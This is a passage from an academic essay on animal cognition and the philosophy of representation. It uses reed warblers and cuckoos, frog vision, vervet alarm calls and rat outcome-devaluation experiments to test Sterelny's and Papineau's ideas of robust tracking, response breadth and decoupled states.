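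The likelihood ratios are invented, and Davies's threshold was for well-matched eggs, not ink-spotted ones. Still, the example suggests why a cuckoo at the nest affected rejection when cuckoos were common, but only together with a neighbour's alarm when they were rare. The example also assumes that the cues are independent, given whether the nest holds a cuckoo's egg. If the neighbours are calling at the same cuckoo that the pair has just seen, their calls provide less additional evidence, and multiplying by 2 again would overstate the chance of a cuckoo's egg.

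A warbler could behave roughly as in the example without calculating anything, by tolerating less difference between eggs whenever there are signs of cuckoos. *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems* (Ruiz-Raya and Soler, 2020) reviews a family of models in which an animal accepts whatever falls within a threshold and moves the threshold as conditions change.

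Perhaps the warbler has a state that registers an odd egg, and cuckoo sightings and alarm calls only make that state easier to trigger. The warbler would still be integrating the cues, but this would complicate the claim that several of them can set up the same state. The experiments on timing count against this as a full explanation, because reed warblers reject even a matching egg if it arrives before their own. At least in that case, something other than the egg's appearance can be enough to trigger rejection.

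Robust tracking also requires that cues can make up for one another. The Argentine ant's two chemical cues cannot do this. The warblers are more flexible across all the experiments, though they may look like the ant in the 2013 and 2014 experiment, where they needed both a sighting and an alarm. They rejected most of the badly matched eggs in the 1980s without any stuffed cuckoo, and they rejected many well-matched ones after seeing a cuckoo. So if a cuckoo avoids giving one of these cues, another can still lead the warblers to reject her egg.

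### What the warbler's state is about

An oddly coloured egg, a grey bird on the nest and the rasping of neighbours stimulate the warbler's senses in different ways. They are connected because cuckoos lay eggs in warblers' nests. If each cue can lead to the same internal state, no single cue is a good candidate for what the state is about, since the state can occur without it. The cuckoo's egg is a better candidate because all the cues are connected to it. Some philosophers therefore think that having several cues matters for a state's content as well as its reliability.

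Dretske developed the argument in *Misrepresentation* (1986), starting from an organism with only one cue. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that align them with the earth's magnetic field. Oxygen is poisonous to them, and in the northern hemisphere this alignment leads them down into water without it. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, they may swim up to their deaths. We could say that the magnets have misrepresented where the safe water is, or that the magnets have correctly indicated the direction of the local magnetic field, which no longer leads away from oxygen. Dretske saw no good reason to prefer the first description when the organism has only one cue.

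He then imagined an organism with two ways of detecting the same danger. Its internal state does not stand for either cue alone, because the other cue can also produce it. That seems to leave the danger itself, but the state could instead stand for "this cue or that cue", which philosophers call a disjunction.

For the warbler, the choice between the two readings affects when the state is in error. Some pairs threw out their own egg after the experimenters had drawn spots on it. Their state was wrong if it was about a cuckoo's egg, but right if it was about "an odd-looking egg, or one that arrives too early, or a doubtful one when cuckoos are about", because the egg did look odd. The disjunctive reading would make the state correct almost every time it occurred. The warblers weigh their cues against each other, so the full list would be more complicated than this one, but it would still contain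 only cues.

Dretske's reply relies on learning. An animal that can learn by association can come to use new cues for the same danger and drop old ones, so the set of cues that produce the state isn't fixed. Dretske argues that if the state keeps the same function throughout, that function cannot be to indicate any particular set of cues. The only candidate that stays the same is the danger itself.

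Dretske's reply assumes that the state's function stays the same through learning, but a critic could say that the state means one list of cues before learning and a longer list afterwards. The reply also needs a reason to count the state before learning and the state after it as the same state. And it doesn't help with animals that have many cues, all inborn. These objections weaken the reply, but it still explains why an open-ended set of cues would be better evidence of distal content than a long but fixed set.

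Reed warblers meet Dretske's condition only in part. Davies reports experiments showing that hosts learn what their own eggs look like and then reject eggs that differ. The cue is therefore a difference from what the bird has learned, rather than a particular colour or pattern. Reed warblers also learn about cuckoos from their neighbours. Female cuckoos may be grey or reddish-brown, and the University of Cambridge describes an experiment, published in 2012, in which researchers placed models of both kinds at neighbouring nests. The warblers became readier to mob the colour their neighbours had mobbed, but not the other. They seem to have learned something about birds of a certain appearance, rather than that cuckoos were nearby. Learning that cuckoos were nearby might have made them warier of both colours.

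That experiment measured mobbing, not egg rejection, so it doesn't show what guides the decision about the egg. A useful follow-up would let warblers watch their neighbours mob a reddish-brown cuckoo, show them a grey one at their own nest, and then test them with an odd egg. If the two encounters still combined in their effect on rejection, the state behind egg rejection would track cuckoos more broadly than the learning behind mobbing does.

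On Millikan's view, distal content does not require several cues, because content depends on biological function. The warblers' mechanism has survived because it gets rid of cuckoos' eggs, and this would be true even if it relied on colour alone. For her, extra cues make the warbler right more often without changing what it represents.

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge instead holds that genuine perception begins with perceptual constancy, the capacity to perceive something as having the same property even when the stimulation it causes changes a great deal. A person sees a white page as white in both sunlight and lamplight, although the light reaching the eye is very different. A perceptual system can do this because it separates the object's properties from the conditions in which the animal perceives it. Responding in the same way to different stimuli is not enough for perception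 on Burge's account, since an animal could do that without separating the two.

An animal can have either constancy or robust tracking without the other. An animal that sees an egg's colour correctly in sun and shade, but has no other cue for a cuckoo's egg, has constancy without robust tracking in Sterelny's sense. Another might combine a smell, a sound and a patch of brightness without constancy for any of them. The egg experiments show that warblers respond to differences in colour, but the experimenters did not vary the light to test whether an egg keeps looking the same to them. Birds may well have colour constancy, but meeting Burge's condition would show only that the warbler perceives properties such as an egg's colour and size. The warbler needs its other cues to tell that the egg is a cuckoo's, because the egg's look alone does not reveal this.

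### Whether the warbler has only one response

Reed warblers can reject an egg by throwing it out or by abandoning the nest and starting again. In *Responses of Reed Warblers Acrocephalus scirpaceus to Non-Mimetic Eggs of Different Sizes*, Stokke, Polačiková and colleagues (2010) compared responses to Chinese quail eggs, which differ from the warblers' own in size and colour, and to reed warbler eggs that differed only in colour. The warblers rejected both kinds equally often, but mostly deserted nests with the quail eggs and mostly threw out the others. Size therefore affected how they rejected an egg more than whether they rejected it. Their response is somewhat flexible, but both methods serve the same aim.

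Mobbing is a more serious reason to doubt that the warbler's response is narrow. A pair that sees a cuckoo can attack her, which may stop her laying, and can also become more likely to reject an egg. Both responses increase when cuckoos are common. At Wicken Fen, Thorogood and Davies found that the proportion of pairs that mobbed a model cuckoo fell from 90% to 38% as cuckoos declined, while responses to jays and sparrowhawks changed little. The simplest explanation might be that a single state registers the presence of cuckoos in the area and affects both defences.

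But two separate systems that both respond to cuckoos would show the same decline. If a single state produced both defences, pairs that mob might also be more likely to reject an egg. The experiment in 2013 and 2014 found no sign of this. Among pairs that had received both kinds of warning, with the neighbour's alarm first, 2 of the 10 that mobbed the cuckoo rejected an egg, compared with 3 of the 8 that did not mob. With only 18 pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a real connection. One state could also lead to different responses in different birds if the risks of each response varied.

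Little bee-eaters, which raise the chicks of greater honeyguides, can show one defence without the other. *The sight of an adult brood parasite near the nest is an insufficient cue* reports that they mobbed 10 of 19 dummy honeyguides and none of 10 dummies of a harmless barbet. Only one pair then rejected a foreign egg, and that pair had seen a barbet. A bird can evidently recognise a parasite well enough to attack it without using that information to decide whether to reject an egg. Reed warblers do use it for that decision, at least under some conditions. Whether mobbing and rejecting then count as two uses of one state depends partly on how one counts responses, a problem that the frog and vervet monkey cases raise more directly.

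Davies notes that even hosts that reject odd eggs never reject the cuckoo chick. This limit is strange because the chick has a brighter, redder mouth than a warbler chick and grows to six times the weight of the adults feeding it. Grim (2006), in *The evolution of nestling discrimination by hosts of parasitic birds*, asks why defences against chicks are so rare when defences against eggs are common. Part of the answer may be that the cuckoo chick's begging manipulates its hosts.

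Most pairs that feed a cuckoo chick kept the egg and may never have registered anything wrong, so their feeding alone does not show that warblers know about the cuckoo and fail to use what they know. A better test is how pairs behave when they noticed a problem but threw out the wrong egg. Davies estimates that warblers faced with a well-matched cuckoo's egg make this mistake in about 30% of rejections, leaving the cuckoo in the nest. If those pairs were any slower to feed the chick, or quicker to give up on it, they would be using the information behind the rejection for more than rejecting eggs. If they fed it exactly as other pairs do, either the information did not last until hatching or it does not affect feeding.

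The chick is also a problem for the claim that the warbler tracks cuckoos robustly. An enormous nestling with the wrong mouth is much better evidence of a cuckoo than a slightly odd egg, and the warblers see it at close range many times a day, yet they never use it as a cue. They use several cues to track a threat at the egg stage, and their known responses are to drive the cuckoo off, throw out an egg or abandon the nest. The warbler is a good case of robust tracking within those limits. It has slightly more response breadth than Sterelny's use of it as an example of tracking might suggest, but far less than we would expect from a belief that there was a cuckoo in the nest.

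## The frog and the vervet monkey: when several responses share one state

A frog turns towards a worm and snaps it up, goes round a barrier, and jumps away from an object that looms over it. Response breadth belongs to a single internal state, so this variety doesn't show that the frog has the breadth the reed warbler mostly lacks, because a separate state could guide each response. Papineau thinks frogs work roughly like this. He writes that the visual information that guides a frog to its prey is quite different from the information that steers it round obstacles, and different again from the information that makes it jump from a threat. He cites evidence that damage to a frog's visual system can disrupt one of these abilities without the others.

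### Rewiring a frog's eye

The neuroscientist David Ingle separated two of these abilities by giving a frog's eye the wrong connections. Most nerve fibres from the eye cross to the opposite side of the brain, and many end in the optic tectum, a midbrain structure that maps what the eye sees. In *Two Visual Systems in the Frog* (1973), Ingle describes removing the tectum on one side. The cut fibres grew back into the remaining tectum, on the same side as their eye. That tectum normally serves the other eye and the other half of the frog's surroundings.

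The frogs then turned the wrong way for food. If it appeared on the right, for example, a frog turned about as far to the left. They made the same mirror-image mistake with threats but still located stationary barriers correctly. Ingle concluded that frogs have two visual mechanisms that can work independently, one in the tectum and one in the thalamus, a region further forward in the brain.

If a frog used a single record of where things were to guide all its behavior, then after the rewiring it should have misjudged the location of barriers as well as food. The state that registers a barrier must therefore be different from the one that registers prey, so the frog's several visually guided responses don't all depend on one visual state.

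The experiment supports only part of Papineau's three-way division, because the responses to food and threats went wrong together. Evidence from toads helps to separate the two. When Ewert (1974) passed an electric current into a toad's tectum, the toad went through its prey-catching sequence of turning, snapping and cleaning its mouth. Current in parts of the thalamus instead made it brace itself or crouch, as toads do when they see a threat. Prey-catching and defence therefore seem to depend on different circuits at some stage. But they don't divide cleanly by brain region, since Krauzlis, Bogadhi and colleagues (2018), in a review of selective attention in animals without a neocortex, conclude that both depend on the tectum, the thalamus and the striatum.

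Ewert's toads also show why the number of movements is a poor measure of response breadth. Turning, snapping and mouth-cleaning are three movements, but a single stimulus in the tectum triggered the whole sequence. It makes more sense to count them as one response, and to count movements as separate responses only when something else the animal registers, knows or needs determines which one occurs.

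Separate pathways can still jointly affect what the animal does. Ingle reported in 1970 that a frog chasing a worm visible to only one eye would go around a barrier visible only to the other. The state that registers the worm can therefore lead to a straight approach or a detour, depending on what else the frog sees. This is a small amount of response breadth, and it suggests that the frog's visual states are less strictly dedicated than Papineau's description implies. The breadth would be more impressive if the state that registers the barrier also steered the frog when it was fleeing, since the same information would then help it both eat and escape.

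Papineau also gives an example in which the separation would be easy to miss. An animal shelters under a tree when it is hot and climbs the same tree when it is hungry. A single state that registers the tree might guide both responses. Or the sight of shade might draw the animal under the branches and the sight of fruit might make it climb, with nothing inside it registering the tree as such. An observer who knew only that both responses involved the tree could not tell which explanation was right.

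### What vervet monkeys do about eagles

Sterelny's first example of response breadth is the vervet monkey. A vervet that recognises a martial eagle may hide, prepare to fight or merely become more alert, depending on other circumstances. This looks like a better example than the frog, because all three are responses to the same thing.

The best-known field evidence comes from vervets' alarm calls. Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler studied them in Amboseli National Park in Kenya and published the results in *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls* (1980). Adult vervets there give one call mainly to leopards, another mainly to martial eagles and a third mainly to pythons. Other monkeys respond differently to each call, but possibly because they have seen the predator. To rule this out, Seyfarth and colleagues played recorded calls from a hidden loudspeaker when no predator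 was present. They did this 88 times and filmed the monkeys for ten seconds before and after each call.

The table gives the number of playbacks in which at least one monkey showed each response for longer after the call than before it. A monkey could show more than one response.

| Call and monkeys' location | Playbacks | Ran up a tree, or higher in it | Ran into cover, or out of the tree | Looked up | Looked down |
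|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard, on the ground | 19 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Eagle, on the ground | 14 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Snake, on the ground | 19 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| Leopard, in a tree | 10 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Eagle, in a tree | 17 | 4 | 5 | 11 | 12 |
| Snake, in a tree | 9 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 9 |

The experiment became famous because different calls had different effects. Leopard calls tended to send monkeys on the ground up trees, while snake calls made them look down. The length and loudness of the calls could not explain these differences. But this finding is not evidence of response breadth, because a monkey with three detection systems, one for each call, would behave the same way.

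Evidence of response breadth has to come from different responses to the same call, and the eagle call provides some. Monkeys on the ground sometimes ran into dense bushes when they heard it, and monkeys in a tree sometimes left the tree. Fischer (2020), in *Nonhuman Primate Alarm Calls Then and Now*, takes this to mean that vervets consider their own location when they decide where to run. But the numbers are small. At least one monkey ran for cover in 6 of 14 playbacks to monkeys on the ground, and at least one left the tree in 5 of 17 playbacks to monkeys in trees. In many of the other playbacks, the monkeys only looked around.

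Sterelny's example also differs from this evidence because the monkey recognises an eagle rather than hearing another monkey's call. Some evidence about recognition comes from the callers. Infant vervets gave eagle calls to many kinds of bird and even to falling leaves, whereas adults gave them mainly to martial eagles. Adults can evidently tell martial eagles from most other things in the air, at least for the purpose of calling.

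### Later studies of alarm calls

Vervets elsewhere have responded less clearly. *Responses of vervet monkeys in large troops* (Ducheminsky, Henzi and Barrett, 2014) describes how two troops in South Africa responded to natural calls and to playbacks of the calls for aerial and land predators. In the thesis behind the paper, *Alarm calls of vervet monkeys*, Ducheminsky (2013) reports the first responses of 154 monkeys across 62 playbacks. Most (94) looked towards the loudspeaker and 20 did nothing visible. Only 40 took evasive action, and it suited the type of predator in just 22 cases. Natural calls produced a similar pattern. Of 136 responses, 65 were looks towards the caller, 39 involved no visible reaction, 17 were suitable evasive actions and 15 were unsuitable ones.

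If the monkeys' evasive actions suit the predator at most half the time, the calls may produce a state no more specific than "danger". That state could lead to many responses, but this would not show that a state about eagles leads to many responses.

The two sites differ in ways that may explain the results. The South African troops were larger and more spread out, and the monkeys were on average 32 metres from the loudspeaker, compared with about 15 metres at Amboseli. Ducheminsky found that monkeys were less likely to take evasive action when a call came from further away, and a monkey that hears a distant alarm can perhaps safely look before it runs. The South African playbacks also did not include snake calls, which had produced one of the clearest responses at Amboseli.

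Some monkeys at Amboseli may also have been copying their neighbours. Ducheminsky suggests that when monkeys are close together, one may run because another runs, which would make the group's response look more uniform than the call alone would. In one of the South African playbacks, nine monkeys were close together and all responded at once in the way the textbooks describe. That is only one playback, but it is a reason to be careful with results that count a response whenever at least one monkey in the group shows it.

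A more recent experiment tested directly whether the situation changes the response to a call. Male vervets in South Africa give similar barks when they see a land predator and when their group is fighting its neighbours. Deshpande, van de Waal and Zuberbühler (2023), in *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys*, played a male's bark to each of eight females twice, once when all was quiet and once while her group was fighting another but she was not taking part. The females looked towards the loudspeaker for longer and were more vigilant when there was no fight, but they did not run to a tree or bush in either situation. The paper also reports startle responses, but its results and discussion are inconsistent about which situation produced them.

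The fight gave the females another explanation for the bark, so it probably affected whether they registered a possible predator at all. If so, the call's different effects in different situations don't show response breadth, because the extra information came in on the input side, as it does when a reed warbler combines an odd egg with its neighbours' alarm. By contrast, a monkey's position in a tree doesn't affect how likely an eagle is to be there, only what the monkey should do about the eagle. A test of response breadth needs this kind of information.

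Work on West African green monkeys, close relatives of the vervet, adds evidence about how quickly these animals learn. At a field site in Senegal, researchers had shown the monkeys model leopards, snakes and eagles, and the monkeys called at the leopards and snakes but largely ignored the eagles. Wegdell, Hammerschmidt and Fischer (2019), in *Conserved alarm calls but rapid auditory learning in monkey responses*, therefore flew a drone above the monkeys, which numbered 80 according to Scientific American's *Monkey Cousins Use Similar Calls*. The monkeys gave alarm calls that closely resembled the eagle calls of East African vervets, and they ran away.

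A few days later, the researchers hid a loudspeaker near a monkey foraging apart from the others and played the sound of the drone. *Green monkey responses to drones*, Fischer's account of the project, reports that the monkey looked up and scanned the sky. Further playbacks supported the conclusion that a monkey can learn what a new sound means from a single encounter.

The calls seem much less flexible. Green monkeys already had a call for a flying object they had never encountered, which Fischer takes as evidence that the link between an aerial threat and the call is largely hard-wired. Calling resembles a detection system in this respect, though running away and searching the sky may depend on something more flexible. Searching was a sensible response to hearing a drone without seeing it, and it differed from the response to the drone itself, which was to run away. One state, combined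 with information about whether the drone was in view, could have produced both responses. Alternatively, the sound might just have been a weaker stimulus than the drone.

### The grain objection

Even if a vervet responds to eagles in several ways, those responses may not come from a single state. Papineau reports this objection, which Sterelny discusses in a footnote and credits to Matteo Mameli and Peter Godfrey-Smith. The monkey may make finer distinctions than "martial eagle", with one state for an eagle far away, another for an eagle at middle distance and a third for an eagle about to strike. Each state may lead to just one response, in which case none of them would have response breadth. The objection depends on how finely we divide up what the monkey registers.

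The distance effect in South Africa fits both descriptions. A monkey might separately register that there is a predator and how far away the call is, then use both to decide whether to run. Or it might have one state for near alarms, which leads to running, and another for distant alarms, which leads to looking.

Let T be the state that the responses supposedly share, and let B be the background, meaning everything else that affects what the animal does. The response is then R = f(T, B). We can treat each pair (T, B) as one compound state, S, and define a rule, g, that gives each pair the same response as before, so that g(S) = f(T, B). Every compound state then has one fixed response. This works for any f, so the problem arises for any pattern of behaviour. If chance also affects what the animal does, R can stand for the probabilities of the different responses.

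For example, let T be either an eagle call or a leopard call, and let B be either "on the ground" or "in a tree". We can describe a vervet as combining what it has heard with where it is. We can also describe it as having four compound states. In the state "eagle call while on the ground" it runs into a bush, and in the state "eagle call while in a tree" it leaves the tree. The second description makes the monkey look like a collection of detection systems.

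The same move works on people, so being able to make it doesn't show that a shared state is absent. We could treat someone's belief about the umbrella in the closet, the sight of rain and a dislike of getting wet as a single compound state with one fixed response, and do the same for every other situation in which the belief matters. That would give us no reason to deny that the person has one belief about the umbrella that plays a part in every situation.

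The formula R = f(T, B) is no better evidence that a shared state exists. It describes the monkey's behaviour correctly whether T is a real state inside the monkey or just our label for several unrelated states. Both possibilities predict the same response in every situation, so observing more of the monkey's normal behaviour cannot show which is true.

The number of situations can still make one description more plausible. Suppose a monkey's response depends on which of three predators is present, which of three distances it is at, and whether the monkey is on the ground or in a tree. A separate state for every combination would require 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 states, each with its own link to a response. A monkey that registered the predator, the distance and its own location separately would need only 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. If the response also depended on whether the monkey had young nearby, the totals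 would be 36 and 10. A brain could easily manage 18 or 36 states, so this argument is weak for a vervet that has three responses to eagles. It is much stronger for a state that combines with a lot of other information, such as a person's belief about an umbrella.

Sterelny answers the objection by saying that even if each finer state has its own response, the state that represents a martial eagle as such has no single response of its own. Papineau calls this "fair enough". The answer works if the finer states have a common part, as the sentences "the eagle is near" and "the eagle is far" share the word "eagle". But the monkey's states for near and distant eagles might be as separate as the frog's states for worms and barriers. If so, the monkey has no state for "martial eagle" as such, and Sterelny's answer assumes what the objection denies.

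Papineau also worries that Sterelny's standard is too easy to meet. Even an animal that can learn only fixed links between stimulus and response could learn to respond one way to a distant fruit tree and another way to a near one, and Sterelny would arguably have to credit it with response breadth. Papineau would rather call a state decoupled if it leads to different responses when combined with different motivational states.

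### Testing for a shared cause

Interfering with the animal can give us more evidence about whether its responses share a state. If one state produces several responses, changing that state should change all of them, but if each response has its own state, it should be possible to change one without changing the others. Suppose an injury stopped a vervet from hiding when an eagle was about to strike, but the monkey still watched distant eagles as carefully as before. That would be good evidence that its states for near and distant eagles were separate.

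Ingle's experiment was a test of this kind, and the frog's responses to food and barriers failed it. The result for food and threats is harder to interpret, because responses can change together without sharing a state of the relevant kind. A blindfold would abolish all of a frog's visual responses, but only because they all depend on the eyes. The rewiring, like a blindfold, affected an early stage of vision. The frogs may have a common state that registers where a moving object is and leads them to approach or flee depending on what it looks like. Or the signals for food and threats may travel along the same bundle of fibres but remain separate.

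Interfering at a later stage would help. For example, an experimenter might silence only the cells in the tectum that respond to small, prey-like objects, then check whether the frog still turned correctly away from threats in the same area. If it did, the two responses would not share those cells. If both responses failed, a shared state would be more likely, though the cells might instead serve two separate functions.

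A change can also affect several responses because it is too general. About three-quarters of the first responses Ducheminsky recorded to playbacks of alarm calls included a startle. The monkeys never startled at other sounds, such as human shouts and baboon barks, though they sometimes looked towards the loudspeaker. Alarm calls may therefore work partly by raising the monkeys' arousal. A calming drug might make a vervet less ready to run, hide or keep watch, but this would show only that all three depend on arousal. To show that they depend on a state concerning eagles, an experimenter would have to change the monkey's responses to eagles without changing its responses to leopards.

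Teaching the monkey something new is one way to make such a specific change in the wild. As Ducheminsky describes it, Cheney and Seyfarth (1988) tested whether vervets learn to ignore a monkey that keeps calling at the wrong times, and whether they then ignore only that type of call or all of the monkey's calls. The vervets learned that such calls could be unreliable.

A version of this experiment could test for response breadth. Researchers could play one monkey's eagle calls repeatedly to vervets on the ground until they stopped running for cover, then play the same calls when the vervets were in a tree. If the vervets then stayed in the tree, but still responded to that monkey's leopard calls, their two responses to eagle calls would have changed together. But the vervets might only have grown used to the sound. Like the blindfold, this would be a change at an early stage that affected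 everything after it.

The green monkeys suggest a better design, in which the animal learns to respond to a new sound instead of to ignore an old one. Suppose a monkey hears the drone only while on the ground, and runs into a bush. Some days later, it hears the drone while in a tree. If it has a separate compound state for each situation, it can have connected the sound only with "threat from above while on the ground", so it should do nothing useful, or perhaps try to do what it did before. If the sound instead sets up a state that registers a threat from above, the monkey can combine that state with its present location and leave the tree, even though it has never done so in response to a drone.

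The monkey might leave the tree in response to any alarming sound, so the experiment would also need a second new sound, which researchers could play while the monkey was looking at a model leopard. A monkey in a tree should stay there or climb higher when it hears the second sound, and leave when it hears the drone. If monkeys reliably did both, it would be hard to argue that they had only separate links from each situation to each response.

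Wegdell and colleagues have shown that green monkeys can learn what a new sound means, which the experiment requires. The field studies at Amboseli and in South Africa recorded what monkeys did on the ground and in trees, but did not change what the monkeys had learned in one place and then test them in the other. So for now, there is much weaker evidence that a vervet's responses to eagles share a state than there is that a frog's responses to prey and barriers don't share one.

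A test that used only sounds would also leave out one of the responses in Sterelny's example, fighting the eagle, because there would be no eagle to fight. Researchers could test this response with a model eagle, but it would have to be more convincing than the papier-mâché one that the green monkeys in Senegal ignored.

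## The rat at the lever: the same information under different wants

A vervet that hides from a nearby eagle but only watches a distant one wants safety both times. Its response varies because it registers something different about the eagle. Papineau prefers cases where the animal registers the same thing but wants something different. On his amendment to Sterelny's definition, a state is decoupled if it leads to different responses when combined with different motivational states. If an animal uses a tree for both shade and food, and the same state registers the tree both times, that state would count as decoupled.

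Papineau writes that belief-like states have "no effects to call their own". Hunger's function is to get food, but a state that registers a tree has no such outcome as its function. It provides information about the circumstances, and this information helps determine which response will get the animal whatever it currently wants.

Decoupled states could be much more common by this standard than Sterelny thinks. He conjectures that they may have appeared only when great apes began to track one another's mental states. Papineau would attribute them to any animal that can use one representation for different needs, which may include the laboratory rat.

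### Adding the want to the state

Papineau expects his standard to avoid the grain objection, the objection that a monkey with several responses to eagles may have several finer states, each with one response. Suppose an animal registers a fruit tree, and also that the tree is close and has no rival in it. This finer state still has no single response, because the animal may shelter or climb depending on its needs. Adding more information to the state therefore doesn't remove decoupling in Papineau's sense.

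The amendment doesn't prevent a critic from adding the want as well and again describing the animal as a collection of fixed links.

It does make the redescription less damaging. "Eagle nearby" registers how things are, so it is a real alternative to "eagle" as an account of what the monkey registers. "Fruit tree while hungry" combines a state that registers the tree with a state whose function is to get food, so it isn't a finer perception of the tree. A belief combined with a desire is supposed to lead to a definite action.

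The critic's stronger objection is that animals can presumably feel their own hunger, and the feeling could serve as another cue. An animal might then have one link from "tree, with a feeling of hunger" to climbing and another from "tree, with a feeling of heat" to sheltering. It would behave just like an animal with a decoupled state. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to teach the animal something while it has one need and test whether it can use the information when it has another.

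### Two ways to learn to press a lever

Papineau imagines a rat that, when a bell rings, presses a lever if it is hungry but pulls a chain if it is thirsty. He uses the example to explain the difference between two kinds of learning from reward. In stimulus-response (S-R) learning, the rat comes to associate the bell with pressing but doesn't register what pressing is good for. In response-outcome (R-O) learning, it also registers which outcome the response produces. Papineau argues that only R-O learning gives the rat a decoupled state. An R-O learner will press at the bell only if it wants the food, whereas an S-R learner will press whether it is hungry or not.

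For much of the twentieth century, psychologists disagreed about how animals learn. Edward Thorndike's law of effect (1911) held that reward strengthens the link between a stimulus and a response, while Edward Tolman argued in 1932 that animals expect particular outcomes. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, remarks that psychologists made little progress until they had behavioural methods to test the theories.

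If the rat stops pressing the lever after being fed, S-R learning could still explain why. The feeling of hunger might have been part of the stimulus. Or hunger might work as a general drive, as Clark Hull proposed in 1943, and make an animal more energetic in whatever it has learned to do. A better test would make the rat want one particular food less while leaving it just as hungry.

### Spoiling the reward

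Adams and Dickinson (1981) devised a test of this kind, which psychologists call outcome devaluation. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the experiment. Hungry rats first learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then let one group eat the pellets and injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. A second group had the same pellets and the same illness, but at separate times. After several rounds, the first group ate fewer pellets. When the experimenters gave the rats the lever again, but with no pellets, the first group also pressed it less than the second.

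Leaving the pellets out of the final test was important because the rats could otherwise have learned during the test that pressing now led to something nasty. Without pellets, they had to rely on what they already knew. An S-R link between the lever and pressing includes nothing about pellets, so an aversion to the pellets should not have weakened it. The rats seem to have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing produced those pellets and that the pellets were no longer worth having.

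Adams and Dickinson also controlled for the possibility that the illness just made the rats less active in the test chamber. Some rats earned one food by pressing and received a second food for free. An aversion to the earned food reduced pressing more than an aversion to the free food did. Rats averse to the earned food still pressed sometimes, and Adams and Dickinson suspected that these remaining presses were habits.

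With one lever, the experiment shows only that a change in what the rat wants can reduce a response. This falls short of Papineau's standard, which requires the same state to lead to different responses. Robert Rescorla came closer to meeting it in the 1990s by training hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for a sucrose solution. He then paired one of the foods with illness. In a test without either food, the rats did less of the action that had produced the food paired with illness. Their hunger and surroundings favoured neither action, so the difference must have come from how much they wanted each food.

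### When pressing becomes a habit

The effect of devaluation can disappear with more training. In an experiment by Adams (1982), which Nelson describes, every press earned a pellet until the rats had earned either 100 or 500. In the test without pellets, the rats that had earned 100 pressed less if the pellets had made them ill. The rats that had earned 500 and been made ill pressed about as much as rats with no aversion. But they pressed less once the lever produced pellets again, which shows that they had acquired the aversion.

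To find out why, Adams had three groups of rats each earn 50 pellets. The first group then earned 50 more in a single session, and the second earned 450 more over nine sessions. The third ate free pellets over nine sessions with the lever withdrawn, and then earned 50 more. Only the first group was sensitive to devaluation. The third group had earned no more pellets than the first but had eaten as many as the second, so eating a lot of the food seems to have contributed to the habit.

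Dickinson explains habits differently, by the relation the rat experiences between how much it presses and how much food it gets. A rat that presses at a steady rate gets food at a steady rate, and no longer finds out what happens when it presses less. This would also explain why the schedule of reward matters. On a ratio schedule, food depends on the number of presses, so faster pressing produces more food. On an interval schedule, a press produces food only after some time has passed, so faster pressing makes much less difference. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found in 1983 that rats remained sensitive to devaluation after training on ratio schedules, but not after similar training on interval schedules.

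Long training doesn't always produce habits, even in rats. Colwill and Rescorla (1985) trained rats extensively on one response and moderately on another, and found both responses equally sensitive to devaluation. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, found that goal-directed control appeared to grow with training. Both results are compatible with Dickinson's explanation, because a rat that switches between responses or presses on a ratio schedule keeps experiencing how its behaviour affects its rewards.

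Researchers have had more trouble producing habits in people. *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, 2009) reported that longer training did produce them. Volunteers pressed buttons for snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they were full. Those who had trained for one day made fewer responses for that snack, but those who had trained for three days did not. However, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit and colleagues, 2018) described five failed attempts to produce habits through longer training.

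People probably do have such habits. Nelson quotes a diary in which someone going to get the car out passed through the back porch and stopped to put on boots and a gardening jacket. The experiments may have failed only because a few days in a laboratory are too short to produce a comparable habit, or because people think about what they are doing when they know they are in an experiment.

These results suggest that asking whether rats have decoupled states is too simple. The same rat might make the same movement to get food early in training and in response to the lever alone later on. After extensive training, the press resembles a learned detection system.

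### Two conditions for intentional action

In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson proposed two conditions for calling an animal's action intentional. The belief condition is that the animal acts because of what it knows about the causal relation between the action and its outcome. The desire condition is that the action depends on whether the outcome is currently a goal for the animal. Nelson gives much the same conditions for calling behaviour goal-directed.

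Devaluation mainly tests the desire condition. To test the belief condition, an experimenter can keep the food equally attractive but change whether it depends on the action. Papineau describes experiments by Dickinson in which rats stopped pressing a lever if food arrived just as often when they didn't press. They kept pressing, however, if a brief flash came before each free delivery. Apparently the rats could attribute the free food to the flash and still treat pressing as a cause of the rest.

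Dickinson, Squire, Varga and Smith (1998) went further by making pressing counterproductive. Rats had learned to press two levers for pellets. The experimenters then began delivering a sucrose solution at random times, but pressing one lever delayed it. Both levers still produced pellets. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever during training pressed less on the one that delayed the solution, while those that had earned 360 on each pressed both equally. A rat's pressing can therefore meet both conditions after moderate training and neither after extensive training.

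### Tasting the food in a new state of need

Papineau, in *Human Minds*, describes an experiment by Dickinson and Dawson that is close to the test the critic's objection requires. They trained rats that were hungry but not thirsty to press a lever for dry food pellets and pull a chain for a sucrose solution. Either would satisfy hunger, but only the solution would relieve thirst. When the experimenters later made the rats thirsty, the rats did not at first favour the chain. But after they had drunk the solution while thirsty, even in a quite different place, they pulled the chain more than they pressed the lever.

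The rats had never relieved their thirst by pulling the chain. If training had only taught them to pull when they were in the chamber and felt hungry, drinking the solution elsewhere should not have helped. They must have remembered something about what the chain produced and used it to meet a need they did not have when they learned it. This is the best evidence so far that what an animal has learned can be separate from the need it had while learning.

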